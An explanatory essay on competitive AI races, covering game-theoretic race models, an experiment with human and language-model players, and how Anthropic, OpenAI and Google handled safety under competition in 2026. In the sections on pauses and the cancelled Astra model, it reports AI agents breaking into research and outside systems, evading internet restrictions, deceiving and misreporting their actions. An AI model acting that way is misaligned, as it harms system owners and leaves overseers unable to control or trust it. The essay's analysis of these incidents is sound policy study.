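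The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains 1 point, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but much less if they range from 0 to 10.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. It would then win, and avoid disaster with a probability of almost s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the second team can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if

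s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. It describes a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

This equilibrium can be terrible for everyone. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 between them. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.2 and the second team's is 0.1. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would be five times higher, at 1 and 0.5. But the second team could then lower its safety to just under 0.9, win the race, and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.9. The leader knows this, so it cuts its own precautions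 first.

We find the overall risk by averaging over all possible gaps between the top two teams. If μ and e are both 1, the average gap is 1/(n + 1). That is also the winner's average safety, so the risk of disaster is n/(n + 1), or 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five.

Less enmity makes the race safer. With two teams, halving e to 0.5 lowers the risk from 2/3 to 5/12. The race is also safer if skill matters more. Raising μ to 4, with e still at 1, lowers the risk to 11/48, or about 23%, because the leader now has to cut corners only if the second team is within 1 point of it, which happens in 7 races out of 16.

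### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also analysed a version of the race in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew their own staff and budgets but had little idea how hard it would be to build AI.

A team in this position has to decide by weighing its expected gains and losses. If it lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth es. But lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

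In another version, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams then cut corners because they have little chance otherwise, while strong teams can afford to be careful. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
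| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when developers don't know their position in the race. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to take less care, but one that doesn't know its position has to weigh a small gain in its chances of winning against a certain loss of safety.

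The last row shows why public knowledge can be worse than private knowledge. When teams know only their own capability, the danger is that a weak team wins, which requires all the others to be weak too and becomes very unlikely as μ grows. When everything is public, the danger comes from a close race, which can happen even between two strong teams. Private knowledge is worse in the third row, where enmity and μ are both low, so the paper does not support a general rule that developers should keep their progress secret. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to agree on anything.

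Adding teams usually increases the danger, but the effect also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%, because at least one of the five is likely to be capable enough to win while taking care.

### When the careless developer bears the risk

In Armstrong's model, the race lasts one move and the disaster hits everyone. The race in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead has many steps, each with a small reward, and a much larger prize for whoever finishes first. A careful developer pays for its precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless one moves at a higher speed, k, but may suffer a setback that wipes out only its own gains. The setback has probability p if the developer never takes precautions, and proportionally less if it sometimes does.

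Han and colleagues modelled competition between developers using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread. In the model, some developers are always careful, some are always careless, and others start out careful and then copy their rival's last move.

If the prize is large and close, two careless developers reach it k times as fast as two careful ones, but have probability p of losing what they win. As a group, developers do better by being careful when k(1 − p) is less than 1. But a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival and half of it from a careless one, while a careful developer gets half against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. The careless developer's shares add up to three times the careful developer's, so carelessness spreads unless 3k(1 − p) is less than 1.

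If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, this produces three zones:

- If p is above 78%, developers take care without being told to.
- If p is between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off taking care, but carelessness spreads anyway. This is the race to the bottom, and regulation helps.
- If p is below 33%, carelessness spreads and developers gain from it as a group. Forcing them to take precautions does harm, because it delays the benefits.

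If the prize is far in the future, the small rewards along the way count for more and careful developers tend to do better. Han and colleagues found cases in which developers were too careful for their own good and should have been encouraged to take risks.

The warning about regulation is sound for a setback such as a failed product, where a one-in-three chance of losing the investment may be worth taking, but much less convincing for a disaster that hurts other people. Han and colleagues report that their results stay the same if the setback also hits the other developers. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone outside the race. Including those people would justify regulation at lower levels of risk.

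### When everyone shares the disaster

It seems obvious that a big enough disaster would make developers hold back, as the prospect of nuclear war has restrained governments. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In this model, two players can each deploy an AGI worth V. Deploying costs I and goes well with probability π. If it goes badly, both players lose D. If it goes well, the player that waited gets a share S of the value. The player that deploys first can expect

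(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever V is more than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But a player expects to gain from deploying, counting the risk of disaster, only if V is more than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because a player there deploys even though it expects to lose.

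Suppose the follower gets nothing, the chance of success is 50%, and a player loses 1 by deploying and 100 in a disaster. A player will then go first if the AGI is worth more than 2, although deploying makes sense in itself only above 102. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead, the second threshold rises to 1,002 and the first stays at 2. The nuclear case is different because a country that does not attack can expect to survive as long as its enemy is deterred too. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth more than 102.

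Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has 40%. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm, letting the rival go first adds 10 units of expected harm. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even if its AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the developers who worry most may race hardest. By the same formula, a developer that trusted its rival's precautions more than its own would have a reason to let the rival go first.

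The weak point of Tan's argument is its assumption that if one player waits, the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of failure. Only then does the disaster cancel out when a player compares deploying with waiting. If the rival might wait too, waiting could prevent the disaster, or at least leave more time for safety research, which makes success more likely in Tan's own model. As Tan acknowledges, Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a much more hopeful conclusion in 2025. In their model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

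Tan replies that they describe players who have not started racing yet, and that restraint no longer protects anyone once a rival is speeding up. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether other developers would hold back if one did. This is a factual question that can't be settled with algebra, but experiments can show how people react to a rival's choices.

### What people did in a race game

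In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the repeated race for money. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. The players competed in pairs, each in the role of a company.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing what the other would choose. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on there was a 20% chance that it would end. When the game ended, the player who was further ahead won 100 units, worth £2.

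Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. The figure was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% in the other two groups. Choosing Unsafe is reasonable when the maximum is 10%, because two players who always do so can expect about 61 units each, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. When the maximum is 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect only about 7 units each, but people in that group still chose it 56% of the time.

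The predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The findings in the title come from later, unplanned analyses, so they need to be repeated before anyone relies on them.

The clearest pattern in those analyses was that people copied their rivals. In the simpler analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. This resembles a race to the bottom, but copying can also encourage safety, because players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival did.

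The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han don't report how often players who were behind chose Unsafe overall. Their regression suggests that after a round in which both players chose Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

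The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much competition increased risk-taking. People may have chosen Unsafe because they were racing, or simply because it paid more. The results are still evidence that people react to what a competitor does. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and a few pounds were at stake. An executive deciding whether to release a frontier model has far more to lose and must answer to colleagues, lawyers and regulators.

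### What language models did in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports results from the same game with AI models as players. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were among the more careful models, at 22% and 33%.

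Players with similar averages can play very differently. Opus 5 responded to the risk far more than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54% was close to the human one, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did. People also differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did.

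Pham and colleagues also tested two language models in races with three to five players. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead or tied for it, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time, compared with 33% when last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%, so its position hardly mattered. Neither language model became steadily more reckless as the number of players grew, although the Armstrong model would usually predict that they would. These tests were small, however, and adding players also changed the payoffs.

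Changing a short description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk had a much larger effect, raising the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. With GPT-5-nano, a description that favoured risk also reversed the effect of position, so that the leaders chose Unsafe most often. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is an artefact, because a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead.

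Such models may also not understand the game well. When questioned about the rules, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, recalled them correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The researchers did not give this test to the larger models, which may well do better. Still, the results are better evidence of how easily instructions change a model's choices than of any settled attitude to safety.

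### How well do the assumptions fit?

In all these models, whoever finishes first gets a special prize. At present, though, several companies sell frontier AI systems, and one that releases second can still make money. In Tan's model, if the follower gets 45% of the value instead of nothing, the threshold for going first in the earlier example rises from 2 to 20. The assumption of a single winner is more plausible if an intelligence explosion turns a short lead into a large one.

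A race with several winners may be less desperate, but it can still be dangerous because more systems are used. In Armstrong's model, only the winner's precautions matter, because nobody else's system is ever used. If five companies instead each deploy a system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%.

The models also differ on who is harmed, and small changes to this assumption have large effects. Tan's result requires the disaster to hit both players equally. Suppose the player that deploys loses 110 and the other loses 100. The extra 10 does not cancel out, so the threshold for going first rises from 2 to 12. Most accidents are unequal in this way, because the company responsible faces lawsuits and loses customers, while its rivals may gain some. Tan's argument is therefore strongest for a catastrophe that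 nobody survives, and much weaker for the kinds of accident that have happened so far. Harm to the public does not enter the developer's calculation unless a law or a lawsuit makes the developer pay for it.

Finally, the players in these models know what they stand to win or lose, whereas real developers disagree about how likely a disaster is. If any one of them can deploy without the others' consent, the most optimistic developer determines the timing, and that developer is likely to underestimate the risk. Tan calls this the "unilateralist's curse", a term from earlier work by Bostrom and others.

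Developers also know more about one another's capabilities than they did in 2013, because companies now publish test scores for each new model that show roughly how capable it is. This moves the industry towards the full-information version of Armstrong's model, which is never safer than the no-information version. But a company can see much less of its rivals' precautions, such as how long they tested a model or which warnings they overruled. In the experiment, players saw every move their rival made and could copy a careful one. A company that cannot see whether its rival is being careful has to guess, and it may cut corners because it wrongly believes its rival has done so.

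### When safety sells

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that precautions slow a developer down, but sometimes they speed development up. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader of the Armstrong paper suggested that an AI might need some degree of safety to be effective in the real world at all. For example, an agent that deletes its owner's files is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

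Suppose that, in the model, precautions still take s points off a team's score, but the team regains a fraction v of those points because a safer system is more useful or wins more customers. Its score is then c − (1 − v)s, which has the same effect as dividing μ by 1 − v. With two teams, full information and μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster was 2/3. If teams regain three-quarters of the points they lose to precautions, the race becomes the same as one in which μ is 4, and the risk falls to 11/48. If they regain more points than they lose, full safety is also the fastest choice, so every team chooses it.

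Competition can improve safety when customers reward it, as when buyers compare cars by their crash tests. In Han's model, developers take care even if no customer rewards them for it, when carelessness is very likely to ruin them.

How far customer demand protects the public depends on which precautions customers can see. They notice when an agent ignores instructions, leaks a document or invents an answer, so developers have a commercial reason to fix these faults. They are much less likely to notice whether a company isolated its test systems properly or spent an extra month looking for rare dangerous behaviour. Some precautions make the product worse for the customer. For example, a classifier meant to stop someone from making a weapon can also block a biologist's legitimate question.

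Competition can therefore push a company to make its products more reliable while also pushing it to cut precautions that protect everyone else. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, where no customer could have compared one company's precautions with another's.

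## Have AI companies cut safety because of their rivals?

To answer yes, we need a case in which a company dropped or shortened a safety step, or made it conditional, and a record that it did so because of competition. Such a record is harder to find, because companies also change their rules for other reasons. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic loosened a rule by allowing six months of improvements to a model between full risk assessments, up from three. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it did so because the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly, which is a reason unrelated to rivals.

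### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest case is a later change to the same policy. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 as a set of if-then promises. For instance, if a model became able to help people make dangerous weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required measures in place before reaching the next level of capability.

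Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that promise. Anthropic wrote that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

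The gap between the two lists widens as models become more dangerous. At its threshold for known biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry. At its threshold for new biological weapons, it recommends that developers protect their models from theft even by well-funded attackers, but its own plan is mainly to apply its existing protections to more kinds of use.

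In an appendix, Anthropic sets out how its plans for a highly capable model depend on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
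- If a competitor introduces a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commits Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a leader cuts its precautions in Armstrong's model of the race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

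Anthropic made a safety promise conditional and gave competition as a reason, but its practices changed less than its wording. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for careless rivals rather than responding to them. It kept the safeguards it already used and added public risk reports every three to six months. The old pledge was also less firm than many people thought. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day, one of the people responsible for the change points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, and accepts that Anthropic was to blame for giving a different impression.

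Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and some of the protections might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND, a research institute, describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". A company without rivals would have faced the last problem too, but it could have kept its promise to pause without worrying about losing its lead.

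### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had made some of its safeguards conditional on what other developers do ten months earlier. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it later rated Astra "critical", has included a section on "marginal risk" since April 2025. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

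The clause rests on an argument that is reasonable for misuse, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. But the argument works badly for loss of control, because OpenAI's agents are no safer when another company's agents have escaped. The clause applies to both dangers, and also to the danger of AI that improves itself.

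The last condition would stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn. However, if a rival were very careless, OpenAI could still lower its safeguards a lot, and it would judge for itself whether doing so was safe. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after its publication. The clause shows that OpenAI planned for a careless rival, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard because of one. In 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

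### Shorter tests, narrower rules and resignations

The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI's new framework followed reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews leave less time to find rare faults. Better tools could make up for the lost time, and the framework does include automated tests. We would need to know what OpenAI left out, and why, before we could blame competition.

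Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first Anthropic model to need a set of safeguards called ASL-3. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Opus 4 with only part of that definition in place. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision. Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that they hardly affected the risk. Both decisions made it easier to release Opus 4 on time. Commercial pressure may have played a part, but Anthropic gave technical reasons, and nobody has produced a document that contradicts them.

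Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. A colleague named Benton, whose first name differs between reports, also resigned. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with drawing attention to AI safety. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in the company had vested, so he gave up money and probably meant what he said. But he did not name a precaution that Anthropic skipped to keep up with a rival, so his warning is not evidence about the effects of competition.

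### The pauses of July to September

Competition does not always overcome caution. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down more than once while their rivals kept going.

On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI then shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) for two weeks on the newest models it was preparing to release. In August, early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led to further limits. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

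OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was slowing down its AI training (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company lost some time, but EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* notes that smaller training runs and tests continued. The Next Web concluded from one of OpenAI's own charts that the company's computing power had "moved rather than stopped".

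Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August. It had halted cyber tests by outside partners and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) quoted an AI commentator known as Roon, who hoped that next time companies would pause "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

Roon had identified the main weakness of this evidence. A company that carries on as before after a serious incident risks another one, along with lawsuits and angry customers. Pausing may then be cheaper even for a company that cares only about profit, so a forced pause is weak evidence of how much a company would give up for safety without an incident.

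OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do less training. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing power. When chips are scarce, pausing training can free some of them for paying customers, which makes the pause less costly.

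The August slowdown also did not stop OpenAI from selling Astra, its most dangerous model. Another Fortune (2026) article pointed out that OpenAI published two posts about the risks of rapid progress within days of starting to release it.

Later that month, OpenAI began a broader pause. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company wrote that it had done this "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure, and it had a reason to stress this because it was arguing for shared standards that would also bind its rivals.

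### A cancelled model and a voluntary delay

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September, is harder to attribute to an incident. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest about what it had done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that the model was not one of those involved in its September pause.

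OpenAI lost a release it had planned for October, but it hoped to train later models from the same base, so it lost less of the underlying work. The faults would also have annoyed customers, who do not want an agent that misreports its own actions. Altman said on CNBC that the model would not have been good for users and described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Concern for safety alone, or for profit alone, may well have led OpenAI to the same decision.

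Anthropic made the most voluntary of these decisions. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that "we undertook it proactively". Anthropic had also kept its own staff from fully using one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It moved people to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

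Amodei called the delays costly but again gave no figure, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Other evidence supports him. A company that trains its next model later will probably sell it later, and Anthropic now has public shareholders, who can sell their shares if its growth slows. Its shares began trading on 19 November, valuing the company at $2 trillion that day. By the time of the announcement, the valuation had dropped to around $1.3 trillion, and the shares had briefly fallen below the offer price.

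Investors did not obviously punish the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on 30 November, though one morning's price can move for many reasons. The announcement also came too late to affect the price at which the company first sold them.

The delay is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic argued in June. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* that the company thought a pause by one developer would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Five months later, Anthropic accepted part of that risk by slowing down alone. But six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause in its old policy, the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and it had not promised to delay again.

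### What Google did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models. Gemini 4 Argon came out around the start of October, and Gemini 4 Carbon, the flagship, followed later that month. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. PYMNTS had drawn a similar contrast between OpenAI and Meta in August, in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

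Google also moved up the rankings. At the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests, with a score of 58. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports a score of 61 for Neon, a mid-range model, which put it third behind larger and slower models. In Google's published comparison, as reported in Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*, Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57. The existence of GPT-6.2 Sol suggests that OpenAI's pause had not stopped it from releasing new models.

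Google's releases are evidence that one competitor did not wait for the others, but Google would probably have released the models even without OpenAI's September pause. A frontier model takes months to build, so Google must have started work on Gemini 4 well before then. A two-point lead on an index also doesn't show that waiting hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, because it doesn't measure how many customers they lost as a result.

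Fast releases also don't prove that Google took less care. Google says that Neon keeps Carbon's protections against severe misuse, and it offers the cybersecurity version only to vetted defenders. In Google's own tests, Neon took actions that did not fit its task in 0.09% of cases and passed 99.2% of honesty checks. Mediasat's *Google представила ИИ-модель Gemini 4 Neon для программирования и научных задач* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google tested Neon as thoroughly as a slower company would have or skipped something important.

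One company's caution can also make it easier for another to be careful. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could now hold back its own strongest models. He suggested waiting until about the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up with Opus 5.5. Google then caught up, at least on the index, but Anthropic still announced its delay. This is some evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up part of its lead, although nobody outside the company knows how much its competitive position influenced the decision.

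### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a company can use competition to make the whole industry safer, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that companies can be made to compete on safety instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this is supposed to work. A careful company publishes its safety techniques so that others can use them, and shares its analysis of the risks so that the public can judge the industry better. Its reputation also attracts skilled people, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it.

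Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders cannot check this. Mowshowitz suggests that people who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice to fit in, and that rivals may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

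The companies' policies are better evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later added classifiers like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. They might have done this anyway as their models improved, but the timing makes it plausible that Anthropic's example helped. However, companies that copy one another's promises may also copy the exceptions. OpenAI reserved the right to respond to a careless rival before Anthropic made its own pledge conditional, although the order does not prove that one led to the other.

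A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. Amodei admits this tension and says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling it, but he thinks its record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz replied in December that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which encourages its rivals to do both. He considers even the best current safety practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, getting rivals to copy those practices faster would do little to make up for reaching superintelligence sooner.

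Amodei also concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company in second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to push for the lead. It is unclear how much influence a company would lose by staying slightly behind, and Amodei's evidence comes from a company at or near the front.

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about whether careful work can make powerful AI safe. Amodei believes it can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz asks why he believes this and how Anthropic would find out in time if it were wrong. The break-ins by Anthropic's agents showed that its practices in 2026 were not good enough to contain even its existing models. Its response to those incidents is the kind of example Amodei hopes others will follow.

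OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a different case for speed. He writes that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument resembles the "saviour premium" in Tan's model, in which a developer races because it trusts its own system more than a rival's. If every developer applied this argument to the others, it could justify almost any speed.

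Some outsiders doubt that the companies want to slow down at all. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, dismissed Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated slowdown, saying that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic's later delay is evidence against the claim that it is unwilling to slow down at all, but it doesn't show how long Anthropic would wait if its rivals pulled further ahead.

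### What would they have done without rivals?

Nobody can test whether a single AI company with no rivals would have been more careful in 2026. It might have tested its models for longer, because its customers could not have switched to a competitor. But it would also have had no pressure to match a competitor's safety policy, and it could not have lost recruits to a more careful AI company. It might also have developed its models more slowly, and so faced some of these decisions years later.

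The best substitute may be to compare what a company does alone with what it would accept if every company had to do it. Amodei wants a waiting period before developers can use a new frontier model to improve later ones, so that self-improving AI cannot run out of control. He recommended that such a rule require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself. Competition is an obvious explanation for the difference. Anthropic may also have wanted to test a short period first, since Amodei said that it might get longer over time. A company also risks little by recommending a strict rule if it doubts that anyone will impose it.

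Internal documents would be better evidence, because executives may be more frank with one another than with the public. The lawsuits against OpenAI could make some of these documents public. Until then, most of the evidence comes from companies that have reasons to shape it. Blaming rivals gives a company an excuse for a weaker policy, and complaining about the cost of a pause makes it look principled and strengthens its case for restricting everyone else.

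Anthropic's policy does allow for one future test of whether competition limits its caution. The company promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, and the February version roughly defines such a model as AI that could fit two years of past AI progress into one. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which suggests that such a model may not be far off, although the two measures may not match exactly. If Anthropic then had a clear lead and delayed for much longer than six weeks, that would be good evidence that competition had been holding it back from being more cautious. If it had a clear lead and kept going at the same speed, competition would no longer explain its pace.

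## Are the United States and China racing to AGI, and would winning be safe?

A law could make every American AI company slow down together, but it would not bind developers in China. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules. His argument assumes that China is trying to reach AGI first, and that the United States would be safer if it won.

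A country can want a strong AI industry without racing to AGI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say a state is racing only if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI first. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals.

### Is the United States racing?

American officials often talk as if the United States is racing China to AGI. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Rendall and colleagues record that in September 2026, after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Trump declared "WHOEVER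 WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the country would stay ahead of China.

Technology executives helped to spread this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang took it out the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest single risk. OpenAI has argued that some rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Executives may believe these arguments, but they also profit if the government takes their advice.

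American policy has been less single-minded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and that many frontier models were open-weight. They would expect much more secrecy in a real race.

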